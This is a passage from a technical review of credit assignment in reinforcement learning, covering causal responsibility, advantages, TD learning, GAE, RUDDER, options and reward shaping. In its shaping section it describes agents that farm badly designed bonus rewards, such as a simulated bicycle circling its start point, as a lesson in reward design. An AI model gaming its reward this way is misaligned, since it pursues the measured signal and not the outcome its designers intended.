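When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may also be unable to tell whether a different action would have worked. Suppose a door has two handles, each of which works in half of all runs, and the agent opens the door by pulling the left one. The right one would also have worked if a single hidden fault disables both handles in half of the runs, but not if exactly one handle works in each run. The agent can pull only one handle per run, so both models fit everything it could ever observe. Yet the leave-one-out difference for choosing left over right is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, while the advantage is 0 in both. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) point out that the choice among such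 models can strongly affect claims about causes. For their experiments, they chose a class of models that rules out one kind of implausible counterfactual.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to holding an agent's later actions fixed when those actions were reactions. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so under the 2015 definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. They propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew when it acted, under which only the assassin's action is a cause.

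Such cases were common in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Most runs, each with 12 actions, had at least two actions that the 2015 definition counted as part of a cause even though the agent would have faced a different situation in the counterfactual. Correcting for this and for cases like the bodyguard's changed the players' shares of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to compute the shares.

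### Praise and blame

A cause can matter more or less. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. An action that was not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. After an 11–0 win, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has 1/6. In the run with two keys, each key has a responsibility of 1/2 and the door has 1.

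These figures measure how close each action came to being decisive. They do not add up to the outcome and are not meant to. The Shapley value, which gives each voter 1/11, is better for dividing a fixed prize among the 11 voters.

People's judgments fit the responsibility formula fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants judged how responsible each player was for the result. The formula predicted their answers better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

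Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the responsibility the agent should have expected before it acted. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Like the advantage, blame is an expected value at the moment of action, so bad luck does not increase it.

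Neither formula settles moral questions. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. The formulas also don't account for duties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's flowers die because the gardener did not water them. The flowers would also have survived if the Queen had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, whose job was to water them.

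### Does learning need anything beyond the advantage?

An agent that learns by trial and error does not have to explain its runs or apportion blame. It only has to choose better actions next time, and there is a strong argument that the advantage is all it needs. If *J* is the expected return of a policy with adjustable parameters, the direction in which to change those parameters to raise *J* fastest satisfies

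$$\nabla J \propto \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. The formula has no term for causes, shares of credit or responsibility. Pignatelli and colleagues accept that action values and advantages have been enough to solve complex tasks.

Other kinds of credit can lead to worse choices. Suppose carrying a key reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent always takes both keys and always opens the door. It earns 0.8 but could earn 0.9 with one key. The Shapley value of each key is 1/6 − 0.1, or about 0.07. Since this is positive, an agent that repeats every action with positive credit will keep carrying both. The leave-one-out difference is −0.1 for each key, and an agent that acts on both differences at once will drop both keys and fail.

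Advantages avoid both errors because each one is defined for a particular state. Leaving the spare key has an advantage of +0.1 for an agent that already has the first key and −0.9 for an agent with no key. An agent that picks the best action in each state ends up with exactly one key. Shapley values can still be useful in training, and some methods for language models use them to divide rewards. But they measure an action's fair share of the reward, which is not always a reason to repeat the action.

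The advantage misses some kinds of influence. If an action replaces a guaranteed reward of 0.5 with an equal chance of 0 or 1, the average stays the same and the advantage is 0, even though the action has changed the possible outcomes. The distributional advantage detects this change by comparing the full distribution of returns with and without knowledge of the action. Pignatelli and colleagues found no experiments showing that it helps in practice, and an agent that maximizes only its average return doesn't need it.

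One argument for a richer notion of credit is that an agent can act optimally without knowing which of its actions were necessary. It only has to find one successful run and repeat it. If it happened to turn left 100 times in a corridor where turning right would have worked just as well, it may treat the left turns as necessary. If the left tiles later become slippery, it has no reason to expect the right ones to work.

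In principle, a full set of exact advantages would correct this mistake. For the perfect agent, leaving the key has an advantage of −1 and stepping right has 0, so the advantages of the actions it does not take show which of its choices matter. However, as Pignatelli and colleagues note, common learning methods stop exploring once they have found a few good runs. Their estimates for the untried actions can then be poor, which makes the advantages unreliable too, because an advantage compares an action with its alternatives.

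Even exact advantages would apply to only one reward and one policy. If the designer now wants the agent to bring the key back to the start, the old advantages are useless, but the door still needs the key. Pignatelli and colleagues expect causal knowledge of this kind to carry over between tasks, just as a robot can use the same map for any destination. Causal knowledge is also much harder to learn from experience than an action value, which only has to capture how actions and returns correlate. Pignatelli and colleagues leave open which measure is best for which problem. For a single fixed task, the case for the advantage is convincing if the agent can estimate it accurately.

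## Why is credit hard to work out from experience?

Even after a designer chooses the advantage as the measure of credit, the agent must estimate it from a limited number of runs. Pignatelli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to three features of a task: a long delay between an action and its outcome, few actions that affect the outcome, and many routes to the same outcome.

### Delay, rare influence and many routes

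In the key-and-door task, 100 irrelevant steps separate taking the key from opening the door. Most learning methods treat closeness in time as a sign of influence, so they tend to credit the last corridor tile before they credit the key. After the agent takes the key, the outcome still depends on what it does at the door. In other tasks, the outcome is already settled and the agent only finds out later. Someone who sends a job application and hears back a month later has done thousands of things in between, none of which affected the answer.

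Credit is hard to work out from experience when actions rarely affect the outcome. A random code opens a four-digit lock once in 10,000 attempts on average, so changing one digit almost never changes the result. Chance events can also make an action rarely matter. If the door jams in 99% of runs, taking the key raises the chance of success by only 0.005, compared with 0.5 when the door always works.

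Delayed rewards are different from sparse ones, though researchers often confuse them. The key-and-door task has a delayed reward, but not a sparse one, because an agent acting at random succeeds in a quarter of its runs. The lock has a sparse reward but hardly any delay. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a method that carries rewards further back in time is little use to an agent that almost never gets one.

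To see the third difficulty, suppose ten keys lie at the start, any of them opens the door, and the agent takes each with probability 0.5. Taking the first key raises the chance of success by only about 0.001, because the agent will almost certainly pick up another. Pignatelli and colleagues call this dilution of credit. Dilution often does little harm to performance, since an agent with many ways to succeed will soon find one, but it makes the effect of any single choice very hard to measure.

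### Failing to find a success and failing to learn from one

An agent may fail to learn to open the door because it never opens it by chance (a failure of exploration), or because it opens it several times without working out which actions did it (a failure of credit assignment). Exploration is easy in the key-and-door task, where 20 random runs have only about a 0.3% chance of all failing. If the agent started out taking the key 1% of the time and trying the door 1% of the time, it would need 10,000 runs on average to succeed once, and no method of assigning credit could help it until then.

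One way to tell whether an agent is failing to find successes or failing to assign credit for them is to make sure it has some successes to learn from. Pignatelli and colleagues cite studies in which several standard agents learned little from a few isolated successes, but did much better when they trained on those successes more often. Replaying an old success does not discover a new one, so at least part of the problem was credit assignment. Nobody knows what rate of success a method needs before it starts to improve. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest comparing methods by that rate, with a lower one being better.

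An agent may need to try a good action many times before it can tell that the action is good. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) finds that the number of tries needed to come across a good action in a given state grows polynomially, while the number of runs needed to estimate its advantage grows exponentially with the steps that remain. For example, if an agent has to get ten more choices right after a good action, each with a 50% chance, the action leads to success only once in 1,024 runs on average, so the agent could take it hundreds of times and see no benefit.

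### How noise hides the key

The simplest policy-gradient method gives every action in a run the same score. Suppose each of the 102 choices in the key-and-door task has its own adjustable preference, which starts out neutral so that both options have a 50% chance. After each run, the method changes the preference for choice *t* in proportion to

$$g_t = (a_t - 0.5)(R - 0.25)$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the agent took the key, stepped left or tried the door, and 0 if it chose the other option. *R* is the reward, and 0.25 is the average reward, which the method subtracts to reduce noise. For the key, there are three cases:

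| What the agent did | Probability | Change in the preference for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Took the key and tried the door | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.75 = +0.375 |
| Took the key and walked past the door | 0.25 | 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125 |
| Left the key | 0.5 | −0.5 × (−0.25) = +0.125 |

The average change is +0.125, which is the signal the agent has to learn from. But in a quarter of all runs, the agent takes the key and the update makes it less likely to take it again, because of what it later did at the door.

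The average change for a corridor choice is zero, since left and right tiles are equally common in successful runs. But each run still pushes the preference one way or the other, with a variance of

$$0.5^2 \times (0.25 \times 0.75) \approx 0.047$$

The variances for 100 corridor choices add up to 4.69, so the standard deviation is 2.17, about 17 times the signal for the key. Averaging over *N* runs divides the variance by *N*, so the standard deviation falls to the size of the signal when 4.69/*N* = 0.125², which gives *N* = 300.

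More generally, with *n* irrelevant choices and a success rate of *p*, the number of runs is

$$N = \frac{n(1-p)}{p}$$

Doubling the length of the corridor doubles this number. Making success rarer can increase it much more. If the agent had to get ten choices right instead of two, *p* would be 1/1,024 and *N* would be about 102,000. *h1* (2025) derives a similar result for language models that must get every step in a chain right. When success is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of sampled answers times the success rate.

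The figure of 300 compares one signal with the noise in 100 other preferences. If every choice has its own preference, as here, the corridor noise doesn't affect the key's preference. The key's own noise matches its signal after only two runs, so the agent would learn to take the key fairly quickly, though it would also pick up some pointless habits in the corridor. But in a neural network the same weights produce all the choices, so an update that favors the left tile can also change what the agent does at the key. The 300 runs apply if all the corridor noise affects weights that the key choice depends on. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a task with 100 turns than in one with a single turn. That estimate also depends on how much the actions interfere with one another.

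Other rewards along the way add noise to the preference for the key. If the corridor contains ten apples worth one point each, and the agent eats each one with probability 0.5, it takes 42 runs instead of two for the signal in that preference to match the noise. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* tested this effect with an agent that had to find a colored square, collect apples for 30 seconds and then pick out the matching square. The agent learned the task when the apples were worth nothing, and learned it more slowly when they were worth one point each. When the researchers kept the average apple reward the same but made it vary more, performance on the matching task collapsed.

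Language models trained on whole-run scores have similar problems. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text. The same correct action received credit when later actions succeeded and blame when they failed. The credit and blame cancelled out, leaving less than 20% of the learning signal. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) explains that the noise in an update builds up like a random walk as the response gets longer. In its experiments, high variance in the updates led to a sudden jump in their size, and then training collapsed.

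### How much information a result carries

With a 25% success rate, learning whether a run succeeded provides

$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

A success-or-failure result provides at most 1 bit of information, when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, it provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the agent could have predicted the failure. In the key-and-door task, the result provides 0.31 bits about whether the agent took the key and nothing about any corridor choice.

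Suppose a learner knows that success depends on exactly two of the 102 choices, but not which two or which option is right for each. There are 20,604 possibilities, so it needs about 14.3 bits to identify the correct one. At 0.81 bits per run, that takes at least 18 runs, whatever method it uses.

*STRIDE* (2026) points out that pass/fail scoring also gives the same 0 to two answers with unrelated errors. The score doesn't show where each error is or why it happened.

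But a small amount of information can be enough if the model already has most of the ability it needs. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that when a model trains on its own answers, all the useful information is in the rewards, which carry at most one bit per answer for pass/fail scores. Sampling many answers separates this information from the noise, because features that lead to success keep appearing with the reward while the rest average out. They trained only 13 numbers in a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and its accuracy on math word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. But they note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in earlier training, so the rewards may have mostly brought out existing skills.

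### When more runs do not help

More runs reduce noise, but some questions about credit cannot be answered from the data, however much there is. The most reliable way to measure an action's effect is to return to the exact state before it and try something else. With a simulator, a researcher can save that state, try each action in a separate group of copies and compare the results. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both groups start from the same state, follow the same policy after the action, and use the same scoring and treatment of chance.

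For a language agent, the state includes more than the conversation. If a coding agent deleted a file at step 30, feeding the first 29 steps back into the model does not restore the file. Even when there are no files to restore, processing the same text again may not recreate the model's exact internal state, which adds noise to the comparison.

Often the only evidence is a log of what happened. Zhang gives an example in which such a log cannot show whether an action helps or hurts. Put in concrete terms, the agent has a red button and a blue button, and a hidden coin lands heads or tails before each run. The agent always presses red on heads and blue on tails, and every run succeeds. The log records the buttons and the results, but not the coin. Two different worlds would produce this log:

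| Hidden coin | Button pressed | Result | Other button in world 1 | Other button in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | Success | Blue would fail | Blue would succeed |
| Tails | Blue | Success | Red would succeed | Red would fail |

In world 1, red always works and blue works half the time, so pressing red instead of blue raises the chance of success by 0.5. In world 2, blue also works half the time but red never works, so pressing red instead lowers the chance by 0.5. If the agent always presses blue, both worlds produce the same log, however many runs it contains. The agent would have to press red once to find out which world it is in.

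A log can show how the effects of two actions differ if it meets two conditions. First, both actions must have been tried in the same situation. An agent that always does the same thing breaks this condition, so its log contains no evidence about the alternatives. Second, the choice between the actions must not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the result. The button example breaks this condition because the agent's choice follows the coin. An agent that learns from its own runs usually meets it if the log includes everything its policy used, because any remaining variation in its choices is random. The second condition is a more serious problem for logs of human experts or other systems, which may have based their choices on things nobody wrote down.

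### Does a longer task need more runs?

For an important class of problems, the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proved this for tasks with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, in which actions work the same way at every step and the total reward is at most 1. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the paper's bound on the number of runs by at most about eight. For these tasks, the result disproved Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that longer tasks unavoidably need many more runs, as the noise calculation suggests.

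A long run visits the same few states again and again, and each visit provides another sample of what an action does there. The learner can therefore recombine these recorded steps to simulate policies it has never tried. It doesn't have to give every action in a run the same score, as the simple policy-gradient method does.

Later work removed even the logarithm. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first efficient algorithm whose number of runs does not depend on the horizon at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved the bound. To get within ε of the best possible return in a problem with *S* states and *A* actions, their algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

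$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^8A^3}{\varepsilon}$$

runs. The first term is what a problem with only one step per run would require, so for very small ε the length of the task adds almost nothing.

For realistic values of ε, however, the second term is enormous. The key-and-door task has about 200 states and two actions, so *S*<sup>8</sup>*A*<sup>3</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical learner would need far fewer runs, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful even for this small task. The theory also holds the number of states fixed as the horizon grows, but in the key-and-door task, a corridor ten times as long has about ten times as many states.

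Large problems break the assumptions more severely. A language agent's state includes all the text so far, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice and has to generalize from similar ones. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends nearly horizon-free guarantees to learners that generalize this way, but the guarantees still require that the rules are the same at every step and that the total reward is limited. If the rules can change from step to step, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the horizon, because a longer task has more to learn.

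The horizon-free algorithms of 2022 and 2026 also assume that the reward for each step is known. Learning from one total score per run can be much harder, even in short tasks. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. When each step has its own reward, the number of runs grows only with the square of the number of features. They also showed that total scores are enough for efficient learning when a single distribution of data can cover the states and actions that different policies reach.

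Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded runs, each with only a total score. If each step of an *H*-step task can earn up to 1 point, getting within ε points of the best policy can take on the order of *H*<sup>4</sup>/ε² runs, even when the result of every action is certain. If the allowed shortfall is a fixed percentage of the maximum score, a task ten times as long needs about 100 times as many runs. If a run scores 1 only when every step succeeds, as in a proof that fails if any line is wrong, the number of runs can grow as 2<sup>*H*</sup>, which is about a million for 20 steps.

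## How is a late reward passed back to early actions?

An agent can judge an action before the run ends if it can estimate the value of each state, because it can compare its estimates before and after the action. Taking the key in the key-and-door task raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, so an agent with accurate estimates could credit this action at once. But it has to learn those estimates from a reward that comes only at the far end of the corridor.

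### Temporal-difference learning

The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state that follows. True values therefore satisfy

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the amount by which a single step departs from this balance:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive error means the step went better than the agent expected. The agent then adds αδ<sub>t</sub> to its estimate $V(s_t)$, where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1.

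With exact values and no discounting, the TD errors in a successful run of the key-and-door task equal the advantages: +0.25 for the key, 0 for each corridor step and +0.5 for the door. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in general, an action's average TD error equals its advantage if the values are exact.

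Richard Sutton developed TD learning in the 1980s. Barto (2019) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the method is unusual because the learner corrects each prediction partly toward its own later predictions, much as Samuel's checkers program did. The evaluator in Minsky's look-ahead machine was a forerunner, and it could also reward the machine along the way, although Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined two learning parts in a system that had to balance a pole. Its only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. One part, the actor, chose the actions. The other, the critic, learned to predict the penalty, so it could give the actor feedback before the pole fell. Many later systems use this actor-critic design, with neural networks for both parts.

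A critic that starts from nothing learns slowly, because each update looks only one step ahead. Suppose all values in the key-and-door task start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. After each of the first four successes, the values of the last few states are:

| Successes | Step 98, with key | Step 99, with key | Step 100, with key | Door, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
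| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The effect of the reward moves back one state per successful run. It reaches the first corridor state in the 101st success, so taking the key gets no credit until the 102nd, and that credit is tiny. The first corridor state needs 201 successes to reach half of its final value.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of TD updates needed to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. In the corridor, the growth depends heavily on the learning rate. With a fixed rate, a corridor twice as long takes about twice as many runs. But if the agent weights everything it has seen equally, so that its learning rate falls as 1/*n* after *n* visits, the number of runs grows roughly as *e* to the power of the corridor's length.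 For 100 steps, that is more than 10<sup>43</sup> runs.

### Looking several steps ahead

An agent can speed this up by adding up several real rewards before it relies on an estimate. The *n*-step estimate of an advantage is

$$\hat{A}^{(n)}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

With *n* = 10, information about the reward moves back ten states per success, so it reaches the key choice in the 11th success instead of the 102nd. With *n* = 102, it gets there in the first.

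Longer estimates are noisier because they include the effects of everything the agent does along the way. Shorter ones are more biased because they repeat any error in the critic's values. More runs average out the noise but not the bias, so Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful, since it can lead an agent to a poor policy however much data it collects.

Eligibility traces are an older way to update many earlier states at once. Each state has a number, its trace, which rises when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. When a TD error occurs, the agent updates every state's value in proportion to its trace, so the first success already has some effect on the value of the corridor's start. If the agent visits a state repeatedly, one version of the method lets the trace build up and another caps it. In a neural network,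 each parameter can have a trace instead of each state.

Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, applies the same weighting to advantages. It averages the *n*-step estimates for all *n*, with each one weighted λ times as much as the one before. The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

If λ is 0, this is the one-step TD error. If λ is 1, it is the actual return minus the critic's estimate, a difference that is unbiased (for the discounted return) but noisy.

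Schulman and colleagues tested values in between on simulated robots. A two-legged robot with 10 motors learned a fast, stable run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. The best settings were a λ of 0.96 to 0.99 and a γ of 0.99 to 0.995, while one-step estimates were too biased to work well. But these robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for moving forward. At the best settings, most of the weight falls on the next 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. That suits running, but the experiments did not test whether GAE can handle a reward that arrives long after the action that led to it.

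GAE is still the usual way to estimate advantages in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that researchers use for robots, games and some language models. Several newer methods for language models compare whole runs instead of using a critic.

### When recency is a poor guide to cause

Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95 and the critic has not yet learned anything. In the key-and-door task, the agent takes the key 101 steps before the reward, so this action receives

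$$(0.99 \times 0.95)^{101} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2% of the update. The last corridor step, which made no difference, receives 94%. The weight halves about every 11 steps, whatever the agent was doing.

The credit for left and right tiles still cancels out over many runs, but it adds noise, and the signal for the key is now much weaker. If all the choices share the same weights, the key's signal takes 300 runs to match the corridor's noise without trace scaling, and about 5.5 million runs when each update is scaled by its trace.

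Pignatelli and colleagues accept that recency may be a reasonable guide once an agent behaves well, because a skilled agent goes straight from the key to the door. Recency is least reliable early in training, when an agent may wander for hundreds of steps between the two.

An accurate critic solves most of this problem. It raises its estimate as soon as the agent takes the key, so credit doesn't have to be passed back along the corridor. The choice of λ then no longer affects the average update, but the discount still does. With γ = 0.99, a reward 101 steps away counts for about a third of its full amount, so the advantage of taking the key is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 without discounting. Schulman and colleagues also explain that a discount below 1 adds bias even when the critic is perfect, while λ adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

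### Predicting the final return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed RUDDER, which trains a network on completed runs to predict the final return at every step. The agent's reward for each step is the change in that prediction, so the method avoids passing values back one step at a time. If the last prediction differs from the real return, the method adds the difference at the end, so the total reward for the run stays the same.

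With perfect predictions, the new rewards in the key-and-door task would be:

| Run | Key choice | Each corridor step | Door choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, tries the door | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Takes the key, walks past the door | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the key now earns 0.5 in every run, even if the agent later walks past the door. The simple policy-gradient method discouraged taking the key whenever the agent later walked past the door. In this ideal case, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Imperfect predictions slow learning but don't change which policies are best, because each run's total reward stays the same.

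The network could still make accurate predictions without crediting the right action, because the agent's state at the door shows whether it has the key. The network could ignore the start of the run and change its prediction only at the end, which would give no credit for taking the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To discourage it, they give the network the differences between successive states, so the key appears in the input only when the agent takes it.

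The method also uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of it. Successive predictions use the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and largely cancel when the method subtracts one prediction from the other. A network without memory would predict the return afresh at each step, and its random errors would look like rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of another method. In one, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 at once and nothing later. Over 100 trials per setting, RUDDER learned all three tasks significantly faster than the other methods, and its speed advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

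They then added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames and three training runs per game. It ended with a higher score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower one in 23. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about half of the time, so this is not evidence of a general improvement. The gains were much larger in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

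| Game | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, the network assigned the reward to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins, although the game awards points only at the end. These results suggest that RUDDER helps when a delayed reward is the main obstacle, but four games with three training runs each are a small sample.

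In the published reviews of the paper (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer pointed out that RUDDER did worse on a significant share of the Atari games and asked for an analysis of when it fails. Another worried that the engineering needed to run it on Atari would discourage other researchers. According to the paper itself, the LSTM takes extra time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can produce false rewards.

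*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) later compared several methods on simulated robots that received one total score after as many as 1,000 steps. Its own method, RRD, generally did better than RUDDER. RRD trains a network to give each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the total score. To save computation, it fits the total using a random sample of 64 steps at a time. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes RRD as intermediate between fitting the total with every step and a much simpler method that gives each step an equal share of the total.

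This comparison does not show which method would better credit the key. A robot's score in these tests is a sum of small rewards that the researchers had hidden, so a method that splits the score into such a sum can recover them. In the key-and-door task, the network could fit every total perfectly by giving a reward of 1 for trying the door with the key and 0 for everything else. These are the original rewards, so the agent would still get no credit when it takes the key.

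Other methods use memory to connect distant events. One gives the agent a memory of earlier moments. When the agent recalls a moment, the method adds some of the current value to the reward for what the agent did then. Another trains a network to predict rewards and treats its attention to each earlier step as that step's credit. A third learns how much each earlier state adds to a later reward, but Pignatelli and colleagues report that this method is stable only within a narrow range of settings. They find that methods of this kind consistently improve on ordinary TD learning in published tests, but that no theory yet guarantees the improvement.

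### Rewards for partial goals

Newell and Minsky wanted a learning machine to get credit for sub-goals as well as for the final result. Minsky also recommended training a machine on a series of increasingly difficult problems, so that it could solve each one by combining methods it had already learned.

The options framework, from 1999, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps, such as "fetch the key" or "walk to the door", with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. An agent that chooses among options makes three decisions in the key-and-door task instead of 102, so with one-step updates, the decision to fetch the key gets its first credit in the third success. Within an option, the agent can learn from a nearer goal, such as reaching the key.

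An agent can learn its options while it learns the task, as in the option-critic architecture from 2017. To increase the return, the agent jointly adjusts the policy inside each option, the rule for stopping it and the policy that chooses among options. Later versions nest options inside other options, although the designer still fixes the number of levels. Learned options add no information about the task, so if the final reward is the only feedback, the agent must still use it to work out which options are worth having.

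For language models, designers now more often reward partial goals directly by scoring intermediate steps. Any such reward can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the designer of the key-and-door task adds a bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key, and the agent can also put the key down. The agent can then earn 1.1 by picking up the key 11 times, which is more than the reward for opening the door.

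*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a similar example. A bicycle moves along a line toward a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point with each move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point, and the bicycle can collect more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

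### Which added rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of added reward that an agent cannot farm. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the potentials in the middle cancel:

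$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of 0, the added rewards sum to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward without this form, there are tasks in which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy, so a designer would need to know more about the task to be sure the reward won't do this.

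In the bicycle example, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive points along the line. A move forward still gains 3 points, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus. In the key-and-door task, if holding the key had a potential of 0.1, the agent would gain 0.1 for picking it up and lose 0.1 for putting it down.

Subgoals can also have potentials. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent had to visit four flags in order and then reach a goal. They raised the potential by the same amount each time the agent collected a flag, so it received a reward at each flag but could not collect that reward twice.

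The most helpful potential is the true value of each state. In the key-and-door task, it would turn the reward for each action into that action's advantage. GAE approximates this by using the critic's estimates as the potential. But a designer who knew the true values would not need the agent to learn them, and the theorem does not guarantee that a rougher potential will speed up learning. On the 20-move task described above, Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried three potentials based on RUDDER's rewards, and agents that used them learned much more slowly than RUDDER.

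Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent given such a reward throughout training makes the same updates as one that instead starts with Φ added to its action values. The potential therefore works like an initial guess, which experience then corrects.

The benefit therefore depends on how the guess compares with the estimates the agent already has. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective without changing the preferences it encodes. With γ = 0.99, lowering every potential except the final state's by 10 adds 0.1 to the reward for each step before the last. If the agent's estimates all start at 0, the actions it has tried can then look better than those it has not, which changes what it explores next. The best policy stays the same, but the agent may take much longer to find it.

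## Can looking back separate an action's effect from luck?

A potential-based reward gives an agent a designer's guess before it acts. After a run, the agent knows how the run ended, and hindsight methods use this knowledge to reassess the earlier actions. The main difficulty is luck, since a good outcome can follow a bad action.

### Treating the result as the goal

A hockey shot that misses to the right of the net would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a training method. The agent's policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs. After each run, the program stores the run with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, such as the final state. The second copy counts as a success. The recorded steps stay valid because the goal affects what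 the agent does but not how the world responds.

In a simple test, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that acts at random almost never succeeds. A standard learner solved the task for up to 13 bits, and with relabeled runs it solved the task for up to 50.

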